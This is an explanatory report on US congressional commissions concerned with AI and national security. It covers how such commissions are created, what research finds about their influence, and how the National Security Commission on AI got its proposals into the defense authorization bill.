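# Congressional Commissions on AI and National Security

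## What a congressional commission is, and how it can affect the law

A congressional commission is an advisory body that Congress creates by statute to study a subject and recommend what the government should do about it. Congressional leaders name most of its members, who are usually experts, former officials or other prominent people from outside Congress. The commission reports to Congress but cannot make law. Journalists often call such a body a blue-ribbon commission, an informal name for any panel of eminent, usually bipartisan outsiders. Since 1989 Congress has created more than 170 commissions, on subjects from the September 11 attacks to the preservation of jazz. In 2018 it created one on artificial intelligence and national security.

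No law defines "congressional commission." *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, uses a working definition of a temporary body that Congress establishes, that has an advisory or commemorative role, that reports to Congress, and that has at least some members appointed by members of Congress. The research staff counted 174 such commissions created from 1989 through 2025. Their list omits the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which does the same kind of work but is a standing body. Anyone interested in AI policy needs a wider definition that includes standing commissions.

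Congress has also called its commissions "boards," "panels" and "task forces," so a body's membership and powers are a better guide than its name to whether it is a congressional commission. A congressional committee has only sitting legislators as members, and they amend bills and vote on whether to send them to the full House or Senate. A task force of members is a group of legislators that party leaders or a committee set up to work out a position. It has no formal power over bills, though its members can vote on bills that reach the floor. A presidential panel reports to the president. The Greenspan Commission on Social Security and the Hart-Rudman Commission on national security both began with executive action rather than a statute.

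Some bodies that Congress creates and receives reports from are not congressional commissions. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the latest edition of the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year, requires the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026), the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, other senior defense officials fill most of the seats, and it has no dedicated staff or budget. It is not a congressional commission because nobody in Congress picks its members and they work for the department they are advising.

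### Three commissions

Congress created the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, and it closed in October 2021. Its main task was to work out how the United States could advance AI for national security and defense. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted at the time that Congress also wanted it to consider the risks of military AI, the ethics of its use and ways to share training data. Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, reported $10 million in funding for the first year.

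The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is the natural comparison for the NSCAI because the same 2018 law created both, although AI was not its subject. Congress asked it for a consensus strategy to defend the country against major cyber attacks. It had 14 members and worked until the end of 2021. Its co-chairs were two sitting legislators, Senator Angus King of Maine and Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin (Martin, 2019, *New Commission Established to Recommend on National Cyber Policy, Strategy*).

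The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the US-China Commission) dates from October 2000 and has no closing date. Its 12 members study how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security and send Congress a report with recommendations every year. In 2024 they called for a Manhattan Project-style program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, released on November 18, 2026, includes a chapter on China's effort to control the layers of AI technology, from chips to models.

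### From statute to closure

Congress creates a commission through a few pages of statute, often inside a much longer law. One spending act of 1998 contained provisions for 12 advisory bodies. The statute sets the commission's mandate, the number of members, who appoints them, what powers they have and when they must finish. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022) gives the example of the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission of 2003. The appointing officials had 60 days to choose the members. The commission had to meet within 30 days of the appointment of a majority, report within 15 months of that first meeting, and close 60 days after reporting. These deadlines allowed about 20 months in total.

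Partisan balance comes mostly from how Congress divides the appointments. The leaders of both parties in both chambers each choose some members, and committee chairs, cabinet secretaries or the president may also have a role. Few statutes set party quotas. For the eight-member Commission on Wartime Contracting, created in 2008, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each chose two members after consulting committee chairs. The two minority leaders chose one each, and the president chose two. Commissions since 1989 have ranged from 5 to 33 members. Most members receive travel expenses but no pay.

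Paid staff usually run a commission's day-to-day work. Most commissions can hire a director, staff and consultants, and borrow employees from federal agencies. The 9/11 Commission had a full-time staff of about 75. A commission's total cost ranges from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, depending mainly on how many people it pays and for how long.

Finding those people and a place for them to work can take six months or more. When Congress has set a calendar date for the report, any delay at the start shortens the time for research. The Solarium Commission is an extreme case. Its final report was due on September 1, 2019, according to a law firm's alert, *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA*. King's office didn't announce the co-chairs until May 2019, and the report came out in March 2020.

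Once they have a staff, commissioners hold hearings, make field visits and ask agencies for information. Congress usually gives them a right to that information but no way to enforce it. Straus found only 12 commissions since 1989 that could issue subpoenas, including the Solarium and 9/11 commissions. The members then negotiate a final report. A simple majority is generally enough to approve it, but Congress sometimes requires more. The 1997 Medicare commission could include only recommendations that 11 of its 17 members approved. A high threshold can produce a report with broad support, or one that is vague on the points where members disagreed.

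A temporary commission then shuts down. This can limit its influence, because Congress may not take up its proposals until months later, when the staff have left and the commission no longer exists to argue for them.

### Executive or legislative branch

Congress can place a commission in the legislative or the executive branch. The Afghanistan War Commission's statute, for example, places it "in the legislative branch." When the statute does not make the branch clear, a commission may count as executive for certain purposes if the president appoints most of its members, and as legislative if Congress does. Much of the practical difference concerns secrecy, which two laws govern.

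The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires the advisory bodies it covers to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their records available. It generally covers bodies that the president or an agency sets up or controls. Congress can exempt a body from some or all of these requirements. If Congress has not said explicitly whether they apply, the head of the sponsoring agency or a court is likely to decide, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024).

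The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from executive agencies and sue if an agency withholds them. The act does not apply to Congress because Congress is not an "agency" under it, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*.

The same gap applies to other bodies in the legislative branch. An April draft from a committee at the National Archives (2026) recommends that Congress close it with new disclosure laws for legislative and judicial agencies. The US-China Commission belongs to the legislative branch, but Congress put the NSCAI in the executive branch even though members of Congress chose most of its commissioners, and that arrangement led to a lawsuit.

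### Routes to influence

A commission cannot vote in Congress or give orders to an agency, and Congress usually has no duty to reply to its report. The main exception is the closing of military bases, where legislators knew that each of them would fight to keep the base at home open. Five times between 1988 and 2005, they authorized a commission to draw up a single list of closures. By law, once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it. None of the three commissions above has had comparable power.

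Critics suspect that legislators sometimes create commissions intending to ignore their advice. The Congressional Research Service records the charge that legislators use commissions to avoid blame, because they get credit for addressing a hard subject without taking a position on it and can disown the advice if it proves unpopular. Even a commission created to avoid blame can have the advantages that defenders cite: outside experts can spend a year or more on a problem that cuts across several committees, and can reach compromises in private that legislators could not reach in a public session.

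The most direct way for a commission to affect the law is to draft legislation, which Congress sometimes tells it to attach to its report. A member of Congress who supports the proposal can then introduce it almost at once, without the weeks of drafting that a recommendation to "strengthen the AI workforce" would require.

Commissioners can also testify. King, as co-chair of the Solarium Commission, was on the witness list for a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in the 2019–2020 Congress. He was an unusual witness because he was a senator. Commissioners who sit in Congress can also offer the commission's proposals as amendments, lobby their colleagues to support them and vote for them. However, in a survey of appointment rules, the Congressional Research Service (2026) observed that panels of outsiders may offer broader expertise than panels made up only of legislators, but give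 Congress less control. A mixed membership like Solarium's is an attempt to get some of both the expertise and the control.

An agency can often reorganize an office or change a policy under powers it already has, so the government can implement a recommendation that Congress never enacted into law. The State Department's creation of a cyberspace bureau may be an example. Tara Rigler, a former NSCAI spokesperson, told The Batch for its article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* that the department had acted in response to the commission's concerns.

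Publicity is the least predictable way for a commission to affect the law. Well-known commissioners attract press coverage that a committee report would not, and a final report can put a neglected subject in the news. The attention is temporary, so it helps to have a bill moving through Congress at the same time.

### Why proposals travel in the defense bill

That bill is usually the NDAA. Most bills never reach a final vote, and a commission's proposal introduced on its own would compete with thousands of others for floor time. The NDAA is one of the few bills Congress treats as "must-pass", so a proposal that gets into the final text is very likely to become law.

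Legislators have long used the annual defense authorization act (NDAA) for more than routine military matters. Basumallik and colleagues note that the fiscal 2019 act effectively banned the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, including Huawei and ZTE, and that the fiscal 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. The NSCAI and the Solarium Commission were also created through the NDAA. Defense One's *NDAA calls for cyber warfare strategy* (2018) credits Senator Ben Sasse with championing the amendment for the Solarium Commission.

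The bill also follows a rough timetable that a commission can plan around. The House passed its version of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) in May, and the Senate passed a different one in June. Negotiators merged the two, both chambers had approved the result by August 1, and the president signed it on August 13. A commission with draft text ready in the spring can take it to the armed services committees, which write the bill, or find a member to offer it as a floor amendment. If it misses both chances, it may have to wait a year.

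Proposals about the military fit easily into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), but those on education or immigration belong to other committees, whose leaders can object to including them. House and Senate negotiators can drop a provision even after one chamber has passed it. The NDAA also authorizes spending without providing the money, so a new program generally needs funding from a separate appropriations act.

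### Why influence is hard to measure

If Congress enacts a measure the year after a commission recommends it, the commission may have caused the law, or it may have endorsed something legislators already planned to do. Commissioners have some reason to favor measures that are likely to pass, because their report will look more successful if Congress later enacts its recommendations.

Congress and the military were already moving in the direction the NSCAI would later recommend before it had any employees. The act that created the commission also ordered the Pentagon, as Davis Wright Tremaine described, to put a senior official in charge of coordinating AI, draw up a strategic plan, develop ethical and legal policies for its use and study the state of the technology. The Pentagon had set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center earlier that year. Some of what followed would surely have happened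 without the commission, though nobody can say exactly how much.

Testimony about a commission's influence is also problematic because the people who know most about its dealings with Congress tend to be its former members and staff. Rigler's account of the State Department bureau may well be right, but she was a spokesperson for the body she was crediting. Influence is even harder to judge when commissioners hold seats in Congress, since King could have proposed cyber legislation even if the Solarium Commission had not existed.

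A count of enacted recommendations can also understate a commission's influence, because it misses ideas that an agency quietly adopts or that a committee rewrites so thoroughly that nobody recognizes the source. And a match between a proposal and a statute does not show that the proposal led to the statute. That takes further evidence, such as dated drafts that passed between the commission and a committee, or a similar bill that had stalled until the commission took it up.

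## What studies of past commissions find about their influence

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, has made the most detailed comparison of national security commissions, examining dozens of them to see which kinds got their proposals adopted. He found that commissions brought about reform more often than their reputation suggests, especially after a crisis.

### Two accounts of what commissions are for

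Many politicians and journalists regard commissions as a way to delay a decision, deflect blame or appear busy. Herbert Hoover wrote in his memoirs that as president he had created commissions chiefly to keep troublesome people occupied, according to Tama's 2011 essay in The Wilson Quarterly, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*. Light (2013), in *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy calling commissions "merely so many Jiminy Crickets chirping in the ears of deaf Presidents." Holland, in *Commission the Truth*, a review of a book that treats presidential panels as damage control, wrote that presidents use them to get through a political controversy, or at least to gain temporary relief from it.

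The rival account is that commissions can break a deadlock because both parties find their advice credible. Tama attributes this credibility to their independence, the stature of their members and, above all, their bipartisan makeup. Commissioners spend dozens of hours together in private. Loud dissent can win publicity for a legislator on a congressional committee, but a commissioner usually gains little from it because a divided report carries less weight. More than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied issued unanimous reports. Such a report can give reformers what his later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, calls a "focal point", a single proposal to rally around when many people want change but disagree about what to change.

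A politician's motive for creating a commission is a poor guide to what it will achieve. In February 2004 President George W. Bush set up a panel to find out why intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tama's 2011 book on his study, *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, cites a Washington Post report that Bush wanted to get ahead of an issue that threatened his reelection. But Tama credits the panel with helping to bring about major intelligence reforms.

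Campbell (2001), in *Discharging Congress*, asked why legislators hand issues to commissions. Members of Congress and their staff gave three main reasons: they lacked expertise, had too much work, and wanted to avoid the issue. Which reason mattered most depended on the politics of the issue and the kind of problem it posed.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, sorted presidential commissions by purpose in her 2004 article *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes*. Agenda commissions try to win public support for something the president wants to do. Information commissions give officials new facts and ideas. Political constellation commissions bring together groups with a stake in an issue to negotiate a compromise. Counting new laws is a poor way to judge an information commission, which can do its job well without changing any law. It can also overstate an agenda commission's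 influence, because the president already backed the measure.

The Congressional Research Service's overview, updated in January 2026, gives arguments for both accounts but does not measure how often either is right. It also reports a separate objection, that commissions shift influence from elected legislators to appointees who do not face voters and may meet in private. Tama responds that commissions' proposals often appeal to the many Americans who identify with neither party.

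Voters may be less impressed by commissions than politicians are. *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments comparing a president who acted alone with one who delegated to a commission. Approval was about the same either way, and respondents didn't expect a commission's policies to work any better. If that result holds for congressional commissions, their credibility matters mainly in Washington, where it gives legislators political cover to compromise.

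### Tama's study of 51 commissions

Tama identified all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of his book with his reply, describes the method in detail. To qualify, a panel had to be temporary and purely advisory, include at least one private citizen, and have a final report due within four years. Either Congress or the executive branch could create it. The NSCAI would meet this definition, but the US-China Commission would not, because it is permanent.

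He measured influence in two ways. First, he checked whether the government had fully or partly adopted each commission's main recommendations within two years. Adoption could mean a new law or a change in agency policy. Second, he interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and government officials who dealt with the same issues, and asked them to rate the commission's impact from one (none) to five (very large).

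The median rating was 2.95, close to the middle of the scale. The 9/11 Commission had the highest rating, 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces had the lowest, 1.33.

*The Impact of National Security Commissions*, the statistical chapter of Tama's book (2011), tests the predictions that a commission has more influence if it responds to a crisis, if the executive branch creates it, or if it has a narrow mandate. The results largely supported all three, and responding to a crisis mattered most. The adoption rates appear in *Recipe for Success* (2025), a guide for future commissions from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), the think tank that houses the Solarium Commission's successor project. Commissions that the executive branch created after a crisis had about half of their recommendations adopted, while those without a crisis behind them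 had about 31 percent fully adopted.

A crisis helps because it temporarily weakens the officials and interest groups who normally block change. Congress takes longer to pass a statute and choose members, so its panels can miss this period, which is one reason Tama gives for their weaker record. Money can cause further delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding a Congressional Advisory Commission* describes one commission that reported waiting more than a year to use funds Congress had already provided. It put off its first official meeting so that the countdown to its deadline would not begin. Congressional panels also tend to be larger and more ideologically mixed, which makes agreement harder. Congress still created 29 of the 45 national security panels established between 1993 and Tama's 2011 essay.

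A narrow mandate lets a commission finish sooner and antagonize fewer people. Tama also considered whether commissions with more expertise had more influence, and concluded that political credibility usually mattered more than specialized knowledge. This makes it harder to choose members for a commission on a technical subject. Congress may well want the best engineers it can find to explain the technology, but a former senator may be better at persuading current senators to vote for a bill.

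The 9/11 Commission is an obvious exception to two of the three findings, since Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Tama accepts this, but argues that much also depends on how commissioners do the job, particularly whether they agree on a report and campaign for it afterward. Harold Brown, who led a 1990s commission on intelligence, told him that getting anything through Congress took an all-out campaign with plenty of media exposure, which his own commission hadn't attempted.

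A commission can also have influence after its report seems to have failed. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years and proposed a homeland security agency. President Bush and his vice president declined a briefing on its proposals. After the September 11 attacks eight months later, Senator Joseph Lieberman called its co-chairs to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

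That is one aide's opinion, but it is plausible, because the commission had a detailed plan ready when legislators suddenly wanted one. The sequence is also unusual. Tama found that other policymakers or experts had already proposed most of what commissions recommend, so a unanimous, bipartisan panel often contributes its endorsement rather than new ideas.

### Other studies and where they disagree

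Light, a scholar of public administration, listed the 100 most significant federal investigations of government failures from 1945 to 2012, by congressional committees as well as commissions, and scored the impact of each on a four-point scale. Sixteen had a great deal of impact, 24 a fair amount, 31 some, and 29 little or none. Twenty-five percent of the commissions reached the top category, compared with 13 percent of the other investigations. Judging from his totals, only about 26 of the 100 investigations were by commissions, so the 25 percent amounts to six or seven cases.

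The best predictor of impact in Light's analysis was what he called durability, meaning that an investigation's findings held attention long enough for someone to act on them. Of the highly durable investigations, 43 percent had a great deal of impact, compared with none of the least durable. This fits Tama's emphasis on campaigning after the report, but durability is already close to a form of impact, so a correlation between the two is unsurprising.

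Light's statistics support putting Congress in charge, while Tama's support the executive branch. They probably differ partly because Light included committee investigations, whose members can write their findings into a bill. Light also cautioned that Congress may simply have had more chances to succeed, since it had run about four times as many investigations as presidents had.

The studies also differ somewhat on consensus. Bipartisan investigations had more impact in Light's simple comparisons, but in his fuller analysis bipartisanship made an investigation less durable. He suspected that bipartisan investigations attract less attention. Journalists may find less to write about in a report that every member supports.

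Zegart reached a bleaker conclusion about intelligence reform. She reviewed 12 major commissions and task forces that examined intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks. Most called for much the same reorganization, but little changed. In his reply to Holsti and colleagues, Tama gave two reasons why his findings differed from Zegart's. She counted only recommendations that the government had implemented, while he counted those it had adopted. Her period also contained no crisis large enough to force the agencies to change. Both sets of findings suggest that commissions are unlikely to achieve much without a crisis.

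FDD's guide is the most recent and most practical study. It draws on interviews with Solarium commissioners and staff, who were assessing their own work. They credited their success to draft legislation, sitting legislators with seats on the right committees, early involvement of federal agencies, and yearly public tracking of each recommendation. The guide presents Solarium as unusually successful because the government had implemented or partly implemented 58 percent of its recommendations within two years. Comparing that with Tama's 31 percent exaggerates the difference, because Tama's figure counts only full adoption.

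### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in 2002. The commission reported in July 2004 that agencies had failed to share information that might have exposed the plot. Its main proposals were a director of national intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies and a national counterterrorism center. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the changes, but public support for the commission was strong. Congress enacted both proposals before the end of the year. The Wilson Quarterly called the law the most important intelligence legislation since the creation of the CIA.

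The attacks alone had not produced this law in nearly three years, though the idea of a single intelligence director went back at least to a 1971 government report. An earlier congressional inquiry into the attacks had ended with harsh dissents from some of its members and attracted little public support. The commission's ten members avoided minority opinions, which one of them, former senator Slade Gorton, attributed partly to their respect for one another. When the attorney general blamed a Democratic commissioner for past counterterrorism failures, her Republican colleagues were among those who defended her.

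The two inquiries concerned the same attacks, so comparing them gives good evidence that the commission made a difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by 2004 the failure to find weapons in Iraq had put the intelligence agencies under further pressure, and some reform might have passed without the commission.

The law was also weaker than the proposal. After the Defense Department objected that a strong civilian chief might neglect military operations, Congress denied the new director much of the intended control over budgets and staff. The commissioners kept campaigning after their commission closed, through a privately funded group that issued report cards on the government's progress. Even so, a privacy board that came out of their recommendations had been almost invisible under two presidents, according to Glenn Hastedt, one of the reviewers in the roundtable. Both the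 director's post and the privacy board would count as successes in a tally of adopted recommendations.

### The base-closure commissions

The base-closure commissions had an advantage over the 9/11 Commission because the bases on an approved list closed if Congress did nothing. Congress did not reject any of the five lists. Light placed base closure in his highest category of impact.

Most legislators already agreed that the country had too many bases, but none wanted to lose the one at home, which economists call a collective action problem. They limited their own ability to protect local bases by agreeing to the closure procedure before they knew which bases were on the list. The all-or-nothing vote then prevented anyone from saving a single base by amendment. A member could still vote against the list and tell voters so, without stopping the closures.

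This procedure works well when legislators agree on the goal but disagree about who should bear the losses. It would be harder to use for a commission that recommends the goal itself. Closing a list of bases also requires little further action from Congress, because the Pentagon can close them under authority Congress has already granted. A new agency or research program needs a statute to define it and an appropriation every year, and few legislators would promise in advance to accept a commission's views on both.

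### The 2010 fiscal commission

President Barack Obama created the National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform in 2010 to propose ways of reducing the federal debt. It is usually called Simpson-Bowles, after its co-chairs, Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles. Their plan combined spending cuts with tax increases. It needed votes from 14 of the 18 members to become the commission's official recommendation, but received 11.

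Tama gave three reasons why Congress and Obama did not adopt the debt commission's plan. The first was the divided vote, which he thought predictable because 12 of the members were sitting legislators under the usual partisan pressures. The second was that few people saw the debt as an emergency. In 1982, by contrast, Social Security was about to run short of money, and the Greenspan Commission made it politically safer for both parties to compromise. The third was that the plan would have directly affected most Americans' living standards, for example through taxes, which reorganizing an intelligence agency does not do.

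The plan also met opposition from Obama's own supporters. Some on the left called the panel the "cat food commission", implying that its plan would leave retirees eating pet food. In *In Defense of Blue-Ribbon Commissions*, Tama thought this hostility was probably one reason Obama never fully embraced the plan, though his later budget proposals borrowed heavily from it.

Sitting legislators can help a commission's proposals through Congress, but they are also subject to party discipline. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how partisan the subject already is. Taxes and Social Security are among the most partisan subjects. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff thought they had benefited because the parties had not yet taken sides on cybersecurity.

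Commissions created after a crisis can also fail to agree. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009, after the worst financial crash in decades. By December 2010 a majority of its members had refused to meet its reporting deadline, and a Hoover Institution writer who had once directed a commission described the body as "essentially disintegrating." He thought the Simpson-Bowles commission, where 11 members voted for painful measures, had exceeded all reasonable expectations.

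### What these comparisons cannot show

The disagreement about Simpson-Bowles reflects a wider problem, which is that ratings of a commission's influence depend on what is counted. Light scored it as having "some" impact, but someone counting enacted laws might give it none, and someone counting borrowed ideas might score it higher. Tama credits a 2006 commission, the Iraq Study Group, with substantial influence because Obama based his plan for ending the war on its report, even though Bush had rejected its main proposals. Hastedt thought Tama's claim went too far.

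Tama's ratings depend on who was available to answer. The median number of interviews per commission was six, and some commissions had only two. Loch Johnson, another of his reviewers, pointed out that the Bremer Commission on terrorism scored higher (3.08) than the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence (2.78). The government adopted none of the Bremer Commission's main recommendations in the following year and a half, while Johnson believed the Aspin-Brown Commission had quietly improved how the agencies worked. Johnson was not neutral, since he had been on the Aspin-Brown staff, but many of the people Tama interviewed weren't neutral either. Tama replied that officials would surely have taken such quiet changes into account in their ratings, though they could have done so only if they knew about them.

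The samples are also small. Splitting 51 commissions by whether there was a crisis and by which branch created them leaves four groups averaging about 13 each, so a few unusual commissions could change a group's result. Nearly all of Tama's cases predate the sharper partisanship of the past 15 years, which could have made bipartisan advice more valuable or easier to ignore.

The hardest problem in measuring a commission's influence is that politicians tend to create commissions when they are already likely to act. An attack or scandal creates demand for reform and often leads to a commission, so if reform follows, the crisis may be the main cause. Something similar may explain part of the executive branch's advantage. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sponsored a commission on the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut partly to advance reforms he already favored. A president or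 cabinet secretary who picks the members and the question has a fair chance of getting recommendations that are easy to accept.

Statistics on 51 cases can't separate these causes. Detailed case studies do somewhat better because they can show that an idea, such as creating a director of national intelligence, had stalled for years before a commission took it up. But they can't show what Congress would have done without the commission.

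Finally, adoption rates give a request for a study the same weight as the creation of a cabinet department. They also don't measure whether a recommendation was good. Tama deliberately set that question aside, so a commission that persuaded Congress to make a serious mistake would count as influential in his data.

### Conditions linked to influence

Despite these weaknesses, the studies suggest what to look for in a commission on AI. Tama's results would predict modest influence for the NSCAI, because it had a broad subject and a congressional mandate and was not prompted by an AI disaster. His study provides statistical support for the first three conditions below. The others rest mainly on case studies and participants' recollections.

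- A recent crisis has created demand for change on the commission's subject.
- The mandate is narrow enough to produce a few clear proposals.
- The executive branch created the commission, or Congress managed to set it up quickly.
- The members have political standing in both parties and agree on a report.
- The report highlights a handful of specific proposals, preferably with draft legislation attached. Tama found no clear evidence that a shorter list of recommendations helps in itself, but journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a few.
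- Someone with power in Congress or the executive branch takes up the proposals. That person may appear only after the report is out, as Lieberman did.
- The commissioners or a successor group keep campaigning and tracking progress after the commission closes.
- The proposals take effect unless Congress rejects them. This is rare, and the evidence comes almost entirely from base closures.

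## How the National Security Commission on AI worked and what it proposed

The NSCAI had no crisis or narrow mandate to help it, but its staff timed their work to the congressional calendar. They sent Congress draft bill text while the armed services committees were writing the NDAA.

### Mandate and members

Representative Elise Stefanik, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats, was the key legislator behind the commission, according to the American Institute of Physics. The *Preface* to the NSCAI's final report lists nine subjects that section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA required the commission to examine: American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological lead, international trends, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future of the technology.

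On six congressional committees, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat each chose one member of the commission. Inside Defense, a trade publication, compiled their choices from congressional records.

| Committee | Republican leader's choice | Democratic leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Eric Horvitz, head of Microsoft's research labs |
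| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland, former Pentagon acquisition official | Robert Work, former deputy secretary of defense |
| House Intelligence | Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle | Steve Chien, AI specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny, former director of the intelligence agencies' research funder | Chris Darby, head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund |
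| House Energy and Commerce | Andrew Jassy, head of Amazon's cloud business | Mignon Clyburn, former communications regulator |
| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University | Ken Ford, head of a Florida research institute |

The Defense Department chose William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore, who had just become head of AI at Google's cloud business. The Commerce Department chose Gilman Louie, the founder of In-Q-Tel. Schmidt became chair and Work, who had been chosen by the other party, became vice chair. Several members worked for companies that sold technology to the government, which later led to a dispute about their business interests.

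Senator Mark Warner had first picked a fellow Democratic senator, Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. Warner replaced him with Darby. As a result, no NSCAI commissioner had a vote in Congress, unlike Solarium's co-chairs, and the NSCAI had to find a member of Congress to sponsor each proposal it wanted enacted.

Money was less of a problem, with $10 million for the first year alone.

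### A late start

Congress wanted an initial report by February 9, 2019, but the commissioners didn't hold their first plenary session until March. At an orientation that month, they heard from the Defense and Commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and members of Congress, according to a press release that the Electronic Privacy Information Center filed as a court exhibit in its lawsuit for the commission's records (EPIC, 2020).

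By June, the House version of the next year's NDAA, *H.R. 2500* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), included a section extending the commission. C4ISRNET (2019), a defense technology news site, reported that the final report would now be due in March 2021. It would reach a newly elected Congress instead of appearing around the November 2020 election, when few legislators would have had time for it.

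The commissioners divided into four working groups. Moore led the group on AI research, Catz led national security applications, Griffiths led workforce, and Matheny led international competition and cooperation. They also set up three special projects on partnerships with companies, responsible and ethical use, and data. According to the NSCAI's *Draft Preliminary Report* (2020), which became public through a FOIA request, commissioners and staff received more than 100 briefings between March and July 2019, some of them classified.

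Work told reporters that he and Schmidt wanted every recommendation to have consensus support, preferably unanimous. He said one reason was to prevent a member with a financial interest from biasing the result.

The initial report, released on July 31, 2019, mostly described what the commission planned to study, and Work admitted that "there's not a lot of substance in the report." EPIC's *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* objected that the report did not mention the risks of AI, the laws of war or the danger of escalation, although Congress had told the commission to consider them. The complaint was reasonable, but an outline is weak evidence of what the commissioners would conclude, and they later addressed all three subjects.

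The commission published an interim report in November 2019 with seven principles and 27 preliminary judgments. The report organized the commission's work into five areas, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, listed as research investment, national security applications, talent, protecting and extending America's technological advantages, and global cooperation.

### Recommendations in time for the defense bill

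In March 2020, a year before its final report was due, the commission published a first batch of recommendations. The NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explained that waiting a year would not serve the national interest, because AI was moving quickly and Congress was about to make its decisions for fiscal 2021. The president had just submitted his budget request, and the armed services committees would write their bills within months. The commission published more batches in July and October, along with a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic.

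The March document was more like a set of working papers for congressional staff than a conventional report. It had six public sections that could each stand alone, and a classified annex on foreign threats. Many recommendations had separate instructions for the executive branch and for Congress. One appendix listed the money requested for each agency, and another contained draft statutory text. In a note above the draft text, the commission called it the staff's best effort and deferred to Congress on drafting and policy.

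The commission's largest request was to double federal spending on nondefense AI research to about $2 billion for fiscal 2021. It cited figures from the National Science Foundation, which had funded $165 million of core AI research in 2018 but turned away another $185 million in highly rated proposals. The commission proposed giving $450 million of the new money to the foundation, $300 million to the Department of Energy and smaller sums to other agencies.

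### One proposal, from finding to statute

The proposal for a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology is the clearest example of the commission's method. In the interim report, the commissioners had judged that successful AI projects inside the Pentagon were not spreading, and that only senior leaders could overcome the bureaucratic resistance. The March document added a precedent, a panel the Pentagon had from 2014 to 2018. Its leaders were the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The commission credited the panel with focusing senior leaders on new technology. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had been deputy secretary for much of that time, so he was in effect asking the government to bring back something he had helped run.

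The commission recommended creating a similar committee under the same three officials. The Pentagon and the intelligence director could have done this without Congress, and the commission urged them to do so immediately. It also wanted the committee written into law so that it would survive changes of leadership.

The draft text of this proposal filled little more than a page. It established the committee, named the three chairs and let them add other officials. The committee's duties were to develop a "strategic vision" for new technology, assess emerging threats, and recommend action to the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence.

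On July 1, 2020, the House Armed Services Committee (2020) took up an amendment from Representative James Langevin, the Democrat who by then chaired the emerging threats subcommittee. The committee listed it as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA." It included the steering committee, with duties worded almost exactly as in the commission's draft. It also included the commission's proposals to train Pentagon recruiters in AI, provide workspaces for employees waiting for security clearances, judge some technical applicants by portfolios of their work, and reward staff who took AI courses in their own time. Stefanik, now the subcommittee's senior Republican, offered a second package of NSCAI recommendations. The House bill, as listed on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor, contains the sections in Langevin's amendment under the same titles.

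Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* reported that the commission then pressed Congress to keep its provisions in the final bill, including the steering committee and the support for university AI research.

Congress adopted the steering committee in a weaker form, as section 236 of the law reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021). The commission had written that the committee "is established," but Congress wrote that the secretary of defense "may establish" it. Congress also removed the intelligence official, which left only Pentagon officials on the committee, and set the section to expire on October 1, 2024. The committee's first duty still covered "organizational change, concept and capability development, and technology investments," in the commission's exact words. According to AGORA,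 Congress later amended the section to include the intelligence leadership, which brought it closer to the original proposal.

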